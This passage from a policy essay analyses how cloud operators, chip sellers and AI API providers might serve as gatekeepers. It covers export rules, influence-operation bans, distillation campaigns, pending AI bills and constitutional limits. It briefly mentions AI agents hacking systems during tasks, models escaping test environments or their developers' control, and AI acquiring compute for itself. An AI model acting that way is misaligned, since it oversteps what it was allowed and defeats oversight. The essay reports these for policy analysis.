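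Data centers that already supplied Chinese companies above the threshold have until February 17, 2027, 90 days from November 19, to get a license. Those that continue without one "face future export restrictions". Aolani, which had been leasing H100 servers to ByteDance since February 2025, may need a license, depending on how many chips ByteDance uses and for what. Morrison Foerster warns that the rule makes contestable claims about whether some earlier arrangements were legal. Operators that apply for a license might therefore be supplying evidence about their own past dealings, which could make some reluctant to apply.

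Cutting off future chip supplies is a sensible penalty for a foreign company with few American assets. The threat works best on operators that plan to grow, and AI chips age quickly enough that most operators will want new ones within a few years. It has less effect on a company set up for a single customer. Such a company could finish its contract and close, and its owners could start another under a different name.

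The rule also addresses gatekeeper shopping between countries in two ways. First, it requires a separate license for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk of diversion. Stan notes that US-based companies are exempt only if they file monthly reports. Second, it threatens countries that tolerate evasion with penalties such as import restrictions. This gives their governments a reason to supervise local operators, although a government that resents the pressure might supervise them only nominally.

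Oversight has a surprising gap inside the United States. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) points out that Chinese companies may still legally build data centers there and use them from abroad. Export rules are poorly suited to preventing this because the chips never leave the country. Without the customer identification rule proposed in 2024, which would have covered American cloud companies renting to foreign customers, the operators that US courts can reach most easily have a lighter duty than those in Malaysia.

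### The first few weeks

Companies near the top of the supply chain reacted almost immediately. Nanos and colleagues cite a report by the Korean outlet Chosun Biz that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. Dell and Super Micro reportedly told customers there that they couldn't deliver servers the customers had already ordered. Data-center operators that had signed up Chinese tenants were reportedly trying to sell their Nvidia chips, and banks had paused loans for related projects. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a summary of the same article, reports that customers or suppliers had delayed or canceled $12.58 billion in cloud business since the rule.

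If these reports are right, the rule has already changed behavior that years of informal concern about Malaysian data centers had not. It did so mainly through companies with a lot to lose. The rule gives lenders no duty to check anything, but they seem to have realized that a data center without chips or tenants can't repay a loan.

The early effects also look indiscriminate. A halt that covers four countries affects a hospital in Jakarta as well as a data-center operator in Johor that rents to a Chinese developer. Some of this follows directly from the new license requirement for those countries, and shipments may resume once BIS starts granting licenses. If they don't, the rule will have caused the same kind of over-blocking as the banks' retreat from money-transfer firms. The operators' attempts to sell their chips also create a smuggling risk. Any sale of restricted chips in these countries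 is likely to need a license, but smugglers could exploit a sudden supply of second-hand chips from owners in financial trouble.

The effect on Chinese AI companies is harder to judge. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), a Reuters story in The Business Times, reports that Moonshot AI expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to 12 or more if it loses all its overseas compute. That is a worst-case forecast, and Moonshot may keep some access if BIS grants licenses or some operators ignore the rule. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* reports that American AI companies are also trying to stop Chinese rivals from training on the output of their models. If Chinese releases slow down in 2027, it will therefore be difficult to say how much of the delay came from cloud operators refusing customers.

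Chinese companies can also train at home, and AIAIAI.FYI reports that SemiAnalysis expects them to move training to China and run finished models abroad. If they train on Chinese chips, the rule will have made their work slower or more expensive. If they train on smuggled Nvidia chips, nobody will be able to cut off their access, as a cloud operator could have done before. Egan and Heim had a similar worry about a ban.

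### Where an operator's checks would help

A cloud or data-center operator is the natural gatekeeper against a barred foreign firm that rents compute. It knows the customer's name and how many chips the customer is renting, and it can end the service in minutes. The main difficulties are that barred firms can rent through shell companies and that some operators would rather keep the business. Requiring operators to identify the real owner of every very large customer, and having inspectors test those checks, addresses both problems better than open-ended liability would. Abroad, regulators need the chip seller's help to enforce this duty, because the threat to withhold chips is often the only penalty that reaches the operator.

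Operators are probably the best gatekeepers available against an unknown actor who wants to train a dangerous model, though they are not especially good ones. An anonymous group that needs thousands of chips would have to give somebody a name and a believable reason. Egan and Heim also mention that the customer could be an AI system trying to acquire compute for itself, which would be harder if customers had to show a real legal identity. The operator should be able to report a large training run by a customer with no known AI business. It can't tell from its own data whether the model is dangerous, so liability for the eventual harm would mostly lead it to turn away unfamiliar customers. If a dangerous model needs less compute than the threshold, an operator that checks only large customers won't investigate the training run.

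When a known developer breaks a safety or reporting rule, the operator can provide its records. If a developer told the government it had trained nothing above 10²⁶ operations, a bill for five times that much compute would cast doubt on the claim. The same records would not show whether the developer skipped a safety test, and if the developer owns its data centers, no one else may have them. A cloud company that owns shares in the developer should have to hand over the figures on a fixed schedule, so that it never has to decide whether to report a company it has invested in.

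Operators that only rent out hardware can do little about the misuse of finished models. A fraudster renting a few chips would look like thousands of other customers. The operator could cut off the account if a victim or the police complained, but it would see the misuse directly only if it also ran the model and received the fraudster's requests, which would make it a model API provider.

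## AI developers and model API providers as gatekeepers

A model API provider has often trained the model it runs, so it can be both a gatekeeper and a possible wrongdoer. People arguing about whether to trust AI companies with oversight often confuse these two roles.

### One company in two positions

Training a model, testing it and deciding whether to release it are the developer's own conduct. If the developer skips a safety test the law requires, it is the primary wrongdoer, and fining it is direct enforcement. When a customer uses the finished model to write malicious software, the primary wrongdoer is the customer, and the developer may be a gatekeeper, provided it still runs the model.

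Developers can look like better gatekeepers than they are when control over their own conduct is confused with control over their customers' conduct. No one knows more about a model, or can cancel its release more easily, than the company that trained it. But that knowledge and control help the company restrain itself, whereas a gatekeeper disrupts misconduct by others. The company may know much less about a customer, perhaps only an email address and a payment card.

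The same confusion can make developers look worse. In a 2026 press release, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, Representative Sara Jacobs argued that "no industry gets to police itself" and complained that AI companies write their own rules while their models break out of test environments and hack other companies. That is a good argument for outside rules on how developers build and test models, but it is little evidence of how they would treat a fraudster with a $20 subscription. A developer gives up far more by canceling the release of a model that cost billions of dollars than by closing an account that brings in $20 a month.

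An AI developer can be both a directly regulated party and a gatekeeper in the same incident. Suppose a customer uses a model to help design a toxin. If the developer skipped a required test that would have revealed this ability, it broke the rule before the customer signed up. If it ran the test but ignored weeks of suspicious requests from the account, it failed as a gatekeeper. An investigator would look for the first failure in the test records and the second in the account logs.

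AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, can also cause harm that no person intended. A customer might ask an agent to repair a program, and the agent might break into another company's system to do it. The customer has done nothing wrong, so the developer has no misconduct to stop, and holding the developer liable is more like product liability than gatekeeper liability.

### What an API provider can see and do

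An API provider is well placed to be a chaperone. It has the text of each request and answer, and it can compare a customer's requests over time. It can suspend an account within seconds or refuse a single request. Refusing a single request limits the damage from mistakes, because an honest chemist loses much less from one refusal than from a suspended account.

A provider can't always tell a request's purpose by reading it, and with so many users, even a small error rate is a problem. Suppose a provider has 100 million users, of whom 10,000 are wrongdoers, and its monitoring software flags 90 percent of the wrongdoers and 0.1 percent of everyone else. The software would flag 9,000 wrongdoers and about 100,000 honest users. If the provider banned everyone flagged, it would ban about 11 honest users for every wrongdoer.

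The provider can reduce these mistakes by having staff review the flagged accounts, or by waiting until a pattern emerges over many conversations. Both take time, and the wrongdoer can keep using the model in the meantime.

### The Russian and Iranian accounts

In *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (October 8, 2026), OpenAI reported banning two groups of ChatGPT accounts that it linked to covert influence campaigns, one from Russia and one from Iran. The Russian group ran a fake research organization in Latin America, mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation there. The Iranian group invented seven journalists and offered their articles about the US-Iran conflict to online publications.

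OpenAI doesn't allow access from Russia, but the Russian operators got around this restriction with VPNs, which disguise a user's location (Antoniuk, 2026, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*). The Iranian accounts also used VPNs.

The Russian operators revealed much more in what they wrote once they had access. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), they mostly used ChatGPT to write internal reports to an unknown superior. OpenAI says that in most cases it didn't see them create campaign material with the model, although they did use it to write some fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings. A filter for propaganda alone would probably have missed the reports, which described the fake organization and its activities. The reports weren't fully reliable,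 because the operators took credit for events they had nothing to do with.

The Iranian campaign had been publishing for more than a year before OpenAI exposed it. OpenAI found nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets, the earliest from July 2025 and the latest from October 2026. Those dates don't show when the operators started using ChatGPT or when OpenAI first noticed them. A real journalist might ask ChatGPT to improve a long article about Iran, but the request becomes suspicious when the same user writes to editors under seven names.

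The bans alone probably did little damage. The fake research organization employed people in Latin America who apparently didn't know about the Russian connection, and they produced much of its published material without AI. OpenAI said the campaigns "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age", with AI making some of the work easier. Operators who lose that help can hire a translator or use another model.

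Malicious users also use other developers' models. In *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), OpenAI reported that an influence operation exposed by Anthropic was linked to a group OpenAI had disrupted the year before. Other people who had used ChatGPT for phishing and malware asked it what more they could automate with the Chinese model DeepSeek.

Exposing an operation (the whistleblower's role) may therefore be more useful than banning its accounts (the bouncer's role), as it was in these cases. An editor who learns that a contributor doesn't exist can stop publishing that person's articles, whichever model the operators use next. OpenAI also shared information with the authorities, and it made the connection to its earlier case because Anthropic had published a detailed report.

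OpenAI says it has exposed 30 covert influence operations in two and a half years, or about one a month. *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) reports that only weeks earlier it had banned another Russian group that was promoting a self-described expert community in Israel. These figures show a sustained effort, but, like the banks' figures for intercepted money, they don't measure how much the gatekeeper missed.

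OpenAI had little reason to tolerate these customers, since two groups of accounts are worth almost nothing to a company of its size and exposing foreign propaganda is good publicity. Its incentive to look for them was weaker, because the harm fell mainly on Ukraine, Latin American voters and readers of the articles. OpenAI pays the full cost of its investigators but gets only part of the benefit, so it will probably investigate less than the public would want. Outsiders can't easily tell how much less, because OpenAI decides what to search for and what to publish.

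### When the gatekeeper is also the victim

Distillation means training one model on the output of another, usually stronger, model. In September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models. The NSA, CISA and FBI advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), alleges that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI have extracted billions of tokens (words or pieces of words) over millions of exchanges since at least late 2024.

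The agencies accept distillation as a legitimate research technique, but they object to the scale of these campaigns and to the companies' evasion of American developers' terms of use and regional restrictions. Some details of the advisory may be unreliable. For example, it lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but Anthropic didn't release that model until the end of September 2025.

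Distillation differs from most misuse because it harms the provider. A rival that cheaply copies a model's abilities can compete with the company that paid to develop them. American developers therefore had a strong commercial reason to stop it, so Kraakman's condition that companies lack sufficient incentive to act on their own was largely unmet. Even so, the copying continued for almost two years, if the agencies are right. The advisory doesn't include the number of attempts the developers blocked, but it suggests that strong incentives aren't enough to prevent misuse when a provider has trouble detecting it or keeping a customer out.

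The Chinese companies spread their requests over many routes. Some went directly to the developer's API, and others went through cloud companies that host American models. Teams shared premium subscriptions. Proxy services known as "transfer stations" disguised where requests came from. When a developer blocked one route, software switched to another.

Suppose a company needs 5 million answers from a developer's model and spreads the requests over 5,000 accounts for 100 days. Each account sends 10 requests a day, fewer than many office workers send. The developer won't catch these accounts by looking for heavy users, but it might notice that they share a payment method or send suspiciously similar questions.

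The task gets harder when a customer goes through an aggregator, a business that sells access to many companies' models through one service. The agencies say that aggregators automatically obscure information about their users. The developer may then see one large, respectable customer instead of thousands of unknown ones. The aggregator earns money from all this traffic and loses nothing when somebody copies the model, so it has much less incentive than the developer to prevent copying. Developers could require aggregators to identify their heaviest users as a condition of supply, much as the card networks put pressure on the spammers' banks. This wouldn't need a new law, although a small developer may not want to threaten a business that brings it many of its customers.

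The agencies recommend watching for new accounts that immediately reach their maximum usage, and comparing what each subscriber pays with how much they use. They also want developers, cloud companies and aggregators to combine their data, because a campaign spread across several of them may not look suspicious to any one of them. Distillation is well suited to such sharing because all the developers are potential victims.

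Another recommendation is that developers "subtly alter" the answers they give to suspected distillers. This is a clever response to gatekeeper shopping, because a customer who is refused knows to try another route, while one who gets slightly worse answers may keep collecting them. The agencies report, however, that the Chinese companies already run quality checks to detect such countermeasures. A provider can also suspect the wrong customer. An honest business that loses its account can complain or go elsewhere, but if it gets subtly worse answers, it may rely on them without learning that anything is wrong.

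Distillation also weakens chip controls. The agencies say it greatly reduces the time and money needed to train an advanced model, so a company that can't get enough compute can partly compensate by copying an existing model. A chip seller or cloud operator can't prevent this, because the requests run on American-controlled machines that the Chinese company never rents.

### Models that anyone can download

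A developer that publishes a model's weights can't read users' requests or suspend their access, as an API provider can, and anyone with the right skills can retrain the model to remove its safeguards. The developer's position is similar to that of a chip seller after delivery, except that users can copy the weights without limit.

Downloadable models also limit what API providers can achieve as gatekeepers of models whose weights they don't release. People running an influence campaign who want better English can probably get it from a model on their own computer. This case is close to the bottom row of the earlier worked example, where almost every blocked wrongdoer finds another supplier.

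API gatekeeping is more useful for abilities that only the most advanced models have, but the advantage is temporary. If downloadable models catch up with the best closed ones after eight months, a provider that stops customers from using a new model for cyberattacks gives software companies eight months to fix their vulnerabilities. That time could be valuable, but if the companies don't use it, the provider has mostly postponed the attacks.

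Distillation can shorten the delay. The advisory says that DeepSeek used American models to produce training data for R1, whose weights it published for anyone to download. A user banned by an American provider could then get some of the same abilities from R1. This harm to the public isn't part of the developer's commercial losses, so the government may want developers to spend more on preventing distillation than they otherwise would.

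Because nobody can recall published weights, the decision to publish them is the last good opportunity to control them. That decision is the developer's own conduct, so a rule about it would regulate the developer directly.

### Three bills to regulate developers

California, New York and Illinois already regulate developers directly, through laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting for the most advanced models, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). California's law, SB 53, is about a year old. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi (2026) expects how the state implements it to affect AI governance well beyond California.

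Congress is considering three federal proposals, none of which had become law as of December 5, 2026. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, explain that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. The main differences are:

| Proposal | Who would test models | Main requirements |
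|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent verification organizations | Evaluations, but no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organizations | Government approval before a model's release |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Government safety standards, tests before internal or external use, and liability for unintended actions that models take against third parties |

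The FRONTIER Act began as a bipartisan bill in July. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), that version scaled its requirements to the developer's size. The requirements included risk-management frameworks, independent audits, incident reports and model cards (documents that describe a model). The bill also aimed to replace the patchwork of state rules with a national standard. Representative Lori Trahan later revised it, and Jay Obernolte, the Republican who led the original, hasn't formally joined the new version.

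The SAFE AI Act draft goes furthest. It would let CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing center, require developers to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow or limit the inputs they use in development. CAISI could also require meaningful human oversight of that development, which in effect could ban fully automated AI research. The sponsors' outline adds incident reporting and civil penalties. The government could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most other measures would take 18 months to start. Hashim and colleagues call this delay the draft's biggest problem, given how quickly AI is advancing.

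For a known, well-funded developer, these proposals fit the problem better than holding its suppliers liable would. They apply to the company that makes the decisions, and the government could act before a catastrophe that would leave the developer judgment-proof. But approval before release, as in the MONITOR Act, doesn't by itself prevent harm from a model that the developer uses only internally. The SAFE AI Act draft would also require tests before internal use.

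### Who pays the evaluators

The FRONTIER and MONITOR bills regulate developers directly, but they also create new gatekeepers. An independent organization that tests and reports on a model is in much the same position as an auditor and can come to depend on its clients in the same way.

A draft bill that Anthropic has shown to lawmakers illustrates the risk. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and report certain imminent dangers within 72 hours of finishing an assessment. Developers could pay the evaluators, as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. The government could block a model only over a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The danger would also have to come from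 a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's control.

The condition on payment rules out the crudest kind of bribery, but an evaluator may still be lenient to keep a client, as Andersen was. An AI evaluator could depend even more on each client, because there are so few leading developers. If it has three clients of equal size, a strict report on one might cost it a third of its revenue. The Commerce Department could assign evaluators to developers and pay them from a levy on the industry, so that a developer couldn't replace a strict evaluator with a more lenient one.

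A White House task force has set a December 31 deadline for developers of the most advanced models to hire outside safety auditors. Senator Adam Schiff, who introduced the MONITOR Act, wrote in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026) that monitors inside AI companies should be "truly independent". Independence is difficult when the company chooses the monitor and can decline to renew the monitor's contract.

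Government evaluators, as in the SAFE AI Act draft, wouldn't depend on developers for fees. But they might still hope to work for the company they evaluate, and the government would have to compete with that company to hire people who understand its models.

### Checking what developers report

Even an independent evaluator can only test a model it knows about. In a September letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other advocacy groups complained that AI companies hadn't been fully transparent about incidents in which they lost control of unreleased models. The groups were campaigning for mandatory audits, but a reporting system still shouldn't assume that every developer will volunteer reports of its worst incidents.

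A cloud company's bills can cast doubt on the training compute that a developer reports. If the developer used more compute than it reported, the bills can't show whether the extra went to serving customers, failed experiments or an unreported model, but evaluators inside the developer can check its explanation against its logs.

The bills would be especially useful if CAISI used the proposed power to limit the inputs to AI development. Compute is the easiest of those inputs to measure, but a limit on it would be hard to enforce if the only figures came from the developer. Suppliers could help much less to enforce a limit on how fast capabilities grow, because a developer can improve a model with a better training method and no additional chips. Suppliers also can't tell whether people are properly supervising automated research.

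Employees are a better source for those questions. A researcher may know that a manager skipped a test or hid an incident, which would not show up in an electricity bill. The coalition's letter cites several whistleblower accounts from the summer of 2026 and mentions legal protection for whistleblowers among other measures Congress should consider.

If government evaluators had full access to a developer's computing logs, the regulator would need suppliers' records less often. But the developer controls its own logs, while the cloud company keeps separate accounts for billing and tax. To hide a large training run, the developer would have to make both sets of records agree, which would be harder than editing only its own logs. The difference would be smaller if the cloud company also owned a large stake in the developer.

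## Legal limits on enlisting private firms, and their accountability

A cloud operator's records can be useful evidence, but the US Constitution limits what the government can make the operator look for or say. The Fourth Amendment restricts searches, and the First Amendment restricts laws that force people to speak as well as laws that silence them. *Compute Monitoring* (Lu, 2025) applies both amendments to cloud operators. Because courts haven't ruled on compute monitoring itself, it relies mostly on cases about phones, email and images of child abuse.

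### When an operator searches for the government

The Fourth Amendment binds the government, not private companies. If an operator reads a customer's files for its own reasons and tells the police what it found, the customer usually has no constitutional complaint. Lu's argument starts from an exception. A company that searches mainly to help the government becomes the government's agent, and its search must meet the same standards as a police search.

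Federal appeals courts use different tests to decide whether a company that conducts a search is acting as a government agent. Several ask whether the government knew about the search and accepted it, and whether the company meant to help the government or to serve its own ends. Others also ask whether the government compelled the search, and compulsion alone can be enough to make the company an agent.

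Most of the useful cases involve child abuse images. Federal law requires online companies to report any they find but doesn't require them to search. One appeals court therefore held that Google wasn't a government agent when it chose to scan users' files. Another accepted Facebook's brief statement that it had its own business purpose. Lu concludes that the Commerce Department's 2024 proposal wouldn't have made cloud companies government agents either, because it would have required them to report training runs they knew about but not to search for them.

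A duty to inspect customers' training data would be much harder to defend in this way. Lu finds no public sign that the leading operators examine the models their customers train, and operators have built products that prevent them from looking. An operator that started looking only because Congress told it to could hardly claim a private motive. It could cite its acceptable-use policy, which bans illegal uses, but that would be weak evidence of such a motive if the operator had never inspected training data to enforce the policy.

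This is in tension with Kraakman's theory. His second condition favors enlisting companies that have too little incentive to act on their own, but their searches look most like the government's. An operator with a strong commercial reason to search is safer legally, though it would probably have searched without a legal duty.

Even when a company searches for its own reasons, officials who follow up without a warrant can't look at more than the company did. Appeals courts disagree about how this limit applies to files that software has flagged but no employee has opened. *What Google Finds, the Government Sees*, an opinion piece in The American Spectator, argues that only the Supreme Court can settle the matter. If an operator's software flagged a training run, an official would be wise to get a warrant before opening the customer's files.

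### What cloud customers can expect to keep private

An official's access to data counts as a search under the Fourth Amendment if it violates a reasonable expectation of privacy. Lu argues that encryption supports such an expectation, just as a lock on a briefcase does. The legal scholar Orin Kerr argued in 2001 that encrypting a message is more like writing it in code or translating it, which the amendment hasn't traditionally protected. Lu cites replies that outsiders can often guess a code word or translate a language but can't guess an encryption key, so encryption does keep them out.

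The **third-party doctrine** is a bigger obstacle for customers. It holds that people lose Fourth Amendment protection for information they voluntarily give to someone else. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment*, the Supreme Court used this reasoning in 1976 to rule that a customer had no expectation of privacy in records held by his bank. Three years later, it applied similar reasoning to the phone numbers a person dials.

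Lu expects courts to treat a cloud customer's usage figures like those phone numbers, since the operator records them for its own business. Encrypted files are different because the customer has taken deliberate steps to stop the operator from reading them, even though the operator stores them.

The U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Chatrie v. United States* (2026) strengthened the second half of this argument after Lu published it. Police investigating a robbery in Virginia obtained Google's records of phones within 150 meters of the building and used them to identify Okello Chatrie as a suspect. The government argued that Chatrie had given up his privacy by letting Google record his location. The Court disagreed by six votes to three. It reasoned that he hadn't shared the records in the ordinary sense of wanting Google to see them, and compared them to emails and documents that users store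 on Google's servers but still regard as their own.

Training data and model weights closely resemble those stored documents. But the Court didn't need the comparison to decide the case, and Paul, Weiss' *Supreme Court Geofence Ruling Expands Constitutional Privacy Protection for Electronic Records* predicts litigation over how far the ruling extends beyond location data. The Court also left standing the older cases on bank records and phone numbers, and a bill for 5,000 chips is much more like a bank record than like location data.

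Detailed hardware data falls in between. Operators already monitor how customers use their machines, for maintenance and security. If analysts learn to infer a model's design from this data, a customer could argue that the data reveals too much to count as ordinary business records. No court has ruled on that argument.

It is also unclear how courts would treat a demand for the names of all customers above a compute threshold. Paul, Weiss calls these "reverse" requests, because investigators start with a characteristic and ask who matches it. Colorado's highest court required a warrant for a reverse search of search engine queries, while Pennsylvania's did not. Compute totals are far less personal than search terms, so a regulator would have the better argument, but a court could still reject it.

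Lu's case against inspecting content also has limits. The Fourth Amendment bans only unreasonable searches. The government can get a warrant for a particular customer if it has good evidence, though a warrant can't easily cover routine inspection of everyone. Courts also allow some warrantless inspections of closely regulated businesses, such as gun dealers and mines, an exception Lu doesn't discuss. Congress might try to treat the training of very large models similarly, but AI lacks a comparable history of regulation.

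Customers could also consent to monitoring. Courts are divided on whether accepting a company's terms of service waives Fourth Amendment rights, partly because most people never read them. That argument is less convincing from a developer whose lawyers negotiated a $50 million contract. Lu notes, however, that the three largest cloud companies' terms don't say the companies will monitor content for the police. If the government made all operators add such a clause, a customer with no alternative could reasonably question whether its consent was voluntary.

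Some of the most likely wrongdoers may have no Fourth Amendment rights. In 1990 the Supreme Court held that the amendment didn't protect a Mexican citizen's homes in Mexico from a search by US agents. A Chinese company renting chips in Malaysia probably wouldn't be protected either, so the Fourth Amendment objection matters most for American customers and for data centers in the United States.

### Facts, opinions and decryption tools

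Companies routinely have to disclose information to the government, and most of these requirements are constitutional. Under *Zauderer*, a 1985 Supreme Court decision, the government can generally require a business to disclose purely factual and uncontroversial information if the requirement is justified and not too burdensome. Otherwise, courts apply stricter tests, the strictest of which requires the government to show that the rule is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest.

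Lu thinks a report of a customer's name, payment details and compute use would easily pass the lenient test, because the operator already has the information and nobody disputes what it means. A report on whether a customer's model could help with cyberattacks is legally much riskier. The operator would have to decide what the model was for, what it could do and which uses were malicious, and would often be guessing.

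The closest precedent is *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (2024), a decision by the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court. A California law required online businesses to write reports on the risks that new products posed to children, with plans to reduce those risks. The court held that this requirement probably violated the First Amendment because it made companies "opine on potential harm to children". The state argued that the reports were confidential, but the court said that forcing a company to speak only to the government can still be compelled speech. It also objected that the law "deputizes covered businesses into serving as censors for the State".

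That reasoning could threaten a duty to judge AI models, but the case can be read more narrowly. EPIC's *Ninth Circuit Strikes Down Portion of California AADC* (2024), from a privacy group that had supported the law, explains the result by the report's focus on harmful content. A company had to decide which lawful material was bad for children, which is close to censorship. Estimating whether a model can find software vulnerabilities is more like testing a product. The broad reading would also have large consequences, since 18 state privacy laws require some kind of risk assessment, according to the National Law Review's *Are Data Practice Risk Assessments at Risk in the US?*. Banks already use judgment too when they report transactions that they merely find suspicious.

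In a second appeal in the case, heard by the same judges, Judge Smith (2026) wrote in *Netchoice, LLC v. Bonta* that the risk-report requirement was still blocked. The court revived other parts of the law because NetChoice, the trade association that sued, hadn't shown how they worked in practice. It is hard for a company to get a whole statute struck down before it takes effect. A compute law might therefore survive an early challenge but fail later, when an operator objects to a specific report.

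A duty to build decryption tools raises the hardest free-speech question. In 2016 the FBI obtained an order for Apple to write software that would bypass the security of a dead attacker's iPhone. Apple argued that forcing it to write the software was compelled speech. The FBI then found another way into the phone, which left the legal question open (Bernabei, Baker and Fabrizio, *Legal Challenges to Compute Governance*, 2024).

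Lu argues that Apple's position would be even stronger for cloud companies. Courts have recognized that computer code can be expression, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google have built their encryption around public promises of privacy. A law requiring them to write a backdoor would force them to contradict those promises. It would also expose every customer's data to find a few dangerous projects, while a determined wrongdoer could add their own encryption.

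The point about breadth is strong. The argument that a backdoor mandate compels speech is weaker, though the mandate may still be a terrible idea for security reasons. Courts distinguish expressive code from code that just makes a machine work, and some scholars put encryption software in the second group when nobody is using it to communicate ideas. Lu replies that the companies' promises make the code expressive. If that were enough, a company could gain constitutional protection from a safety rule by advertising that its products would never comply with it.

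### Three duties under both amendments

The objections affect different duties very differently:

| Duty on a cloud operator | Is it a government search? | Is it unlawful compelled speech? |
|---|---|---|
| Report a large customer's identity and compute use | Probably not, because these are the operator's own business records | Probably not, because the report is factual |
| Judge whether a customer's model is dangerous | Depends on what the operator has to examine | Quite possibly, especially in the Ninth Circuit |
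| Inspect a customer's training data | Probably, if the law compels it | Unsettled, if the operator has to build decryption tools |

The duty to report identity and compute use also has the most political support. *Closing the Remote Access Loop*, in Issues in Science and Technology, notes that both the Trump and Biden administrations have proposed it. The article describes how Shenzhen University used restricted Nvidia chips through Amazon's cloud, which became known only because Reuters journalists read Chinese procurement documents. A report from Amazon would have been a more dependable way to find out.

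Legislators can avoid much of the trouble with the second duty by requiring operators to report facts instead of opinions. A law could name a safety test and require the operator to report whether the customer supplied a result. A public agency would then decide what the result means.

Lu generally advises collecting objective measurements of compute and developing technology that proves compliance without exposing anything else. Lu admits that the figures that are easiest to collect lawfully may be poor indicators of danger. Bernabei and colleagues want similar limits for monitoring software built into chips, but their examples of acceptable data include snapshots of model weights. Weights are among a developer's most valuable secrets, so such a system would be intrusive even if it excluded the training data.

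### Large companies as private regulators

A duty can be constitutional and still give a company too much power over its customers. Van Loo studies this problem in *The New Gatekeepers*, where he calls a large business that regulators require to police others an "enforcer-firm." Besides technology companies, his examples include BP, which must audit the operators of offshore oil platforms, and American Express, which must monitor independent debt collectors.

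Regulators like this arrangement partly because they are short of staff. Goldman Sachs had about 950 compliance employees in 2016, while the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) had 416 people to examine Goldman and many other large banks. An enforcer-firm deals with its business partners every day, so it often knows more about them than an official would. The agency usually regulates the enforcer-firm already, so supervising it costs less than supervising a new set of outside inspectors.

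Van Loo stresses that nobody has properly tested how well private firms enforce rules. For government enforcement, by contrast, he cites a study in which more frequent inspections reduced factories' air pollution by about 3 percent. Some private enforcement is only for show. In one case, a health company sent a telemarketer written reprimands, and its representative then reassured the telemarketer that they were just "so nobody can say that I never told them lol".

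A company that enforces rules diligently can also create an accountability problem. A business punished by a government agency can usually ask for the reasons and go to court. Van Loo explains that the fair-procedure and open-records laws binding agencies don't apply to enforcer-firms, and that courts have refused to treat even electric utilities and nursing homes as part of the state under the Constitution. A cloud operator could therefore count as a government agent when it opens a customer's files but as an ordinary private company when it ends that customer's service.

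### A startup refused by its competitor

Suppose a startup wants to spend $10 million on chips to train a programming assistant. It applies to a cloud operator that sells its own assistant. As part of its legally required checks, the operator asks who owns the startup, what it is building and how it plans to test the model. Two weeks later, the operator rejects the application, citing "compliance risk".

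The operator may have refused the startup honestly, because it found an investor it couldn't identify or was just over-blocking. But it may also want to keep a rival out of the market, and the startup can't tell which. Either way, the operator has learned the startup's plans. Van Loo raises a similar worry about Amazon, which has a reputation for studying the businesses it hires and then taking over their work.

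Competition between clouds gives the startup some protection. Suppose renting chips to the startup would earn the operator $3 million in profit, and the startup's product would reduce the operator's profit by $8 million. If the operator refuses and the startup can get chips elsewhere, the operator loses the $3 million and gains nothing. Refusing is more profitable than renting only if the refusal has more than a 37.5 percent chance of keeping the startup out of the market. This may help explain why Google rents compute to Anthropic, whose models compete with its own.

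A startup wrongly refused by one operator can turn to another, but wrongdoers can do the same, which makes gatekeepers ineffective against them. Measures against this gatekeeper shopping, such as sharing warnings between operators, therefore make each mistaken or dishonest refusal more harmful. If every operator sees the first one's warning, the startup may be unable to rent chips from anyone. A law that closes off other suppliers needs to give refused customers another remedy.

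### Safeguards for refused customers

The law could begin by defining when an operator must refuse a customer. An owner on the Entity List or a forged document is a clear trigger, while "suspicious activity" lets an operator refuse almost anyone. Clear triggers are easier for wrongdoers to avoid, so operators should still be able to report vaguer suspicions, but they shouldn't be able to claim that the law required them to refuse a customer on that basis.

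A refused customer also needs to know which trigger it met and to have a quick way to challenge the decision. An appeal that takes a year is useless to a startup that will run out of money in six months. Anti-money-laundering law, however, bars banks from telling customers about suspicious-activity reports. A compute law could keep reports secret but still require firms to give reasons for refusals, though even a short explanation might help a smuggler work out which shell company to replace.

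Secret demands for data need a different solution, because customers can't contest demands they don't know about. David Kris, a former US assistant attorney general, told Lawfare that a company will notice if the government comes for the servers in its basement, but not if the data is in the cloud. Lawfare's *David Kris on Data Proxies for Clients of Cloud Service Providers* outlines his proposal that customers appoint a highly trusted person as a "data proxy", who could contest a demand when the operator isn't allowed to tell the customer. A proxy wouldn't stop an operator from misusing what it learned, so the law should also bar compliance staff from passing customers' plans to the operator's sales and product teams. For the most sensitive information, Van Loo suggests that a public agency or an independent inspector may work better than a potential competitor.

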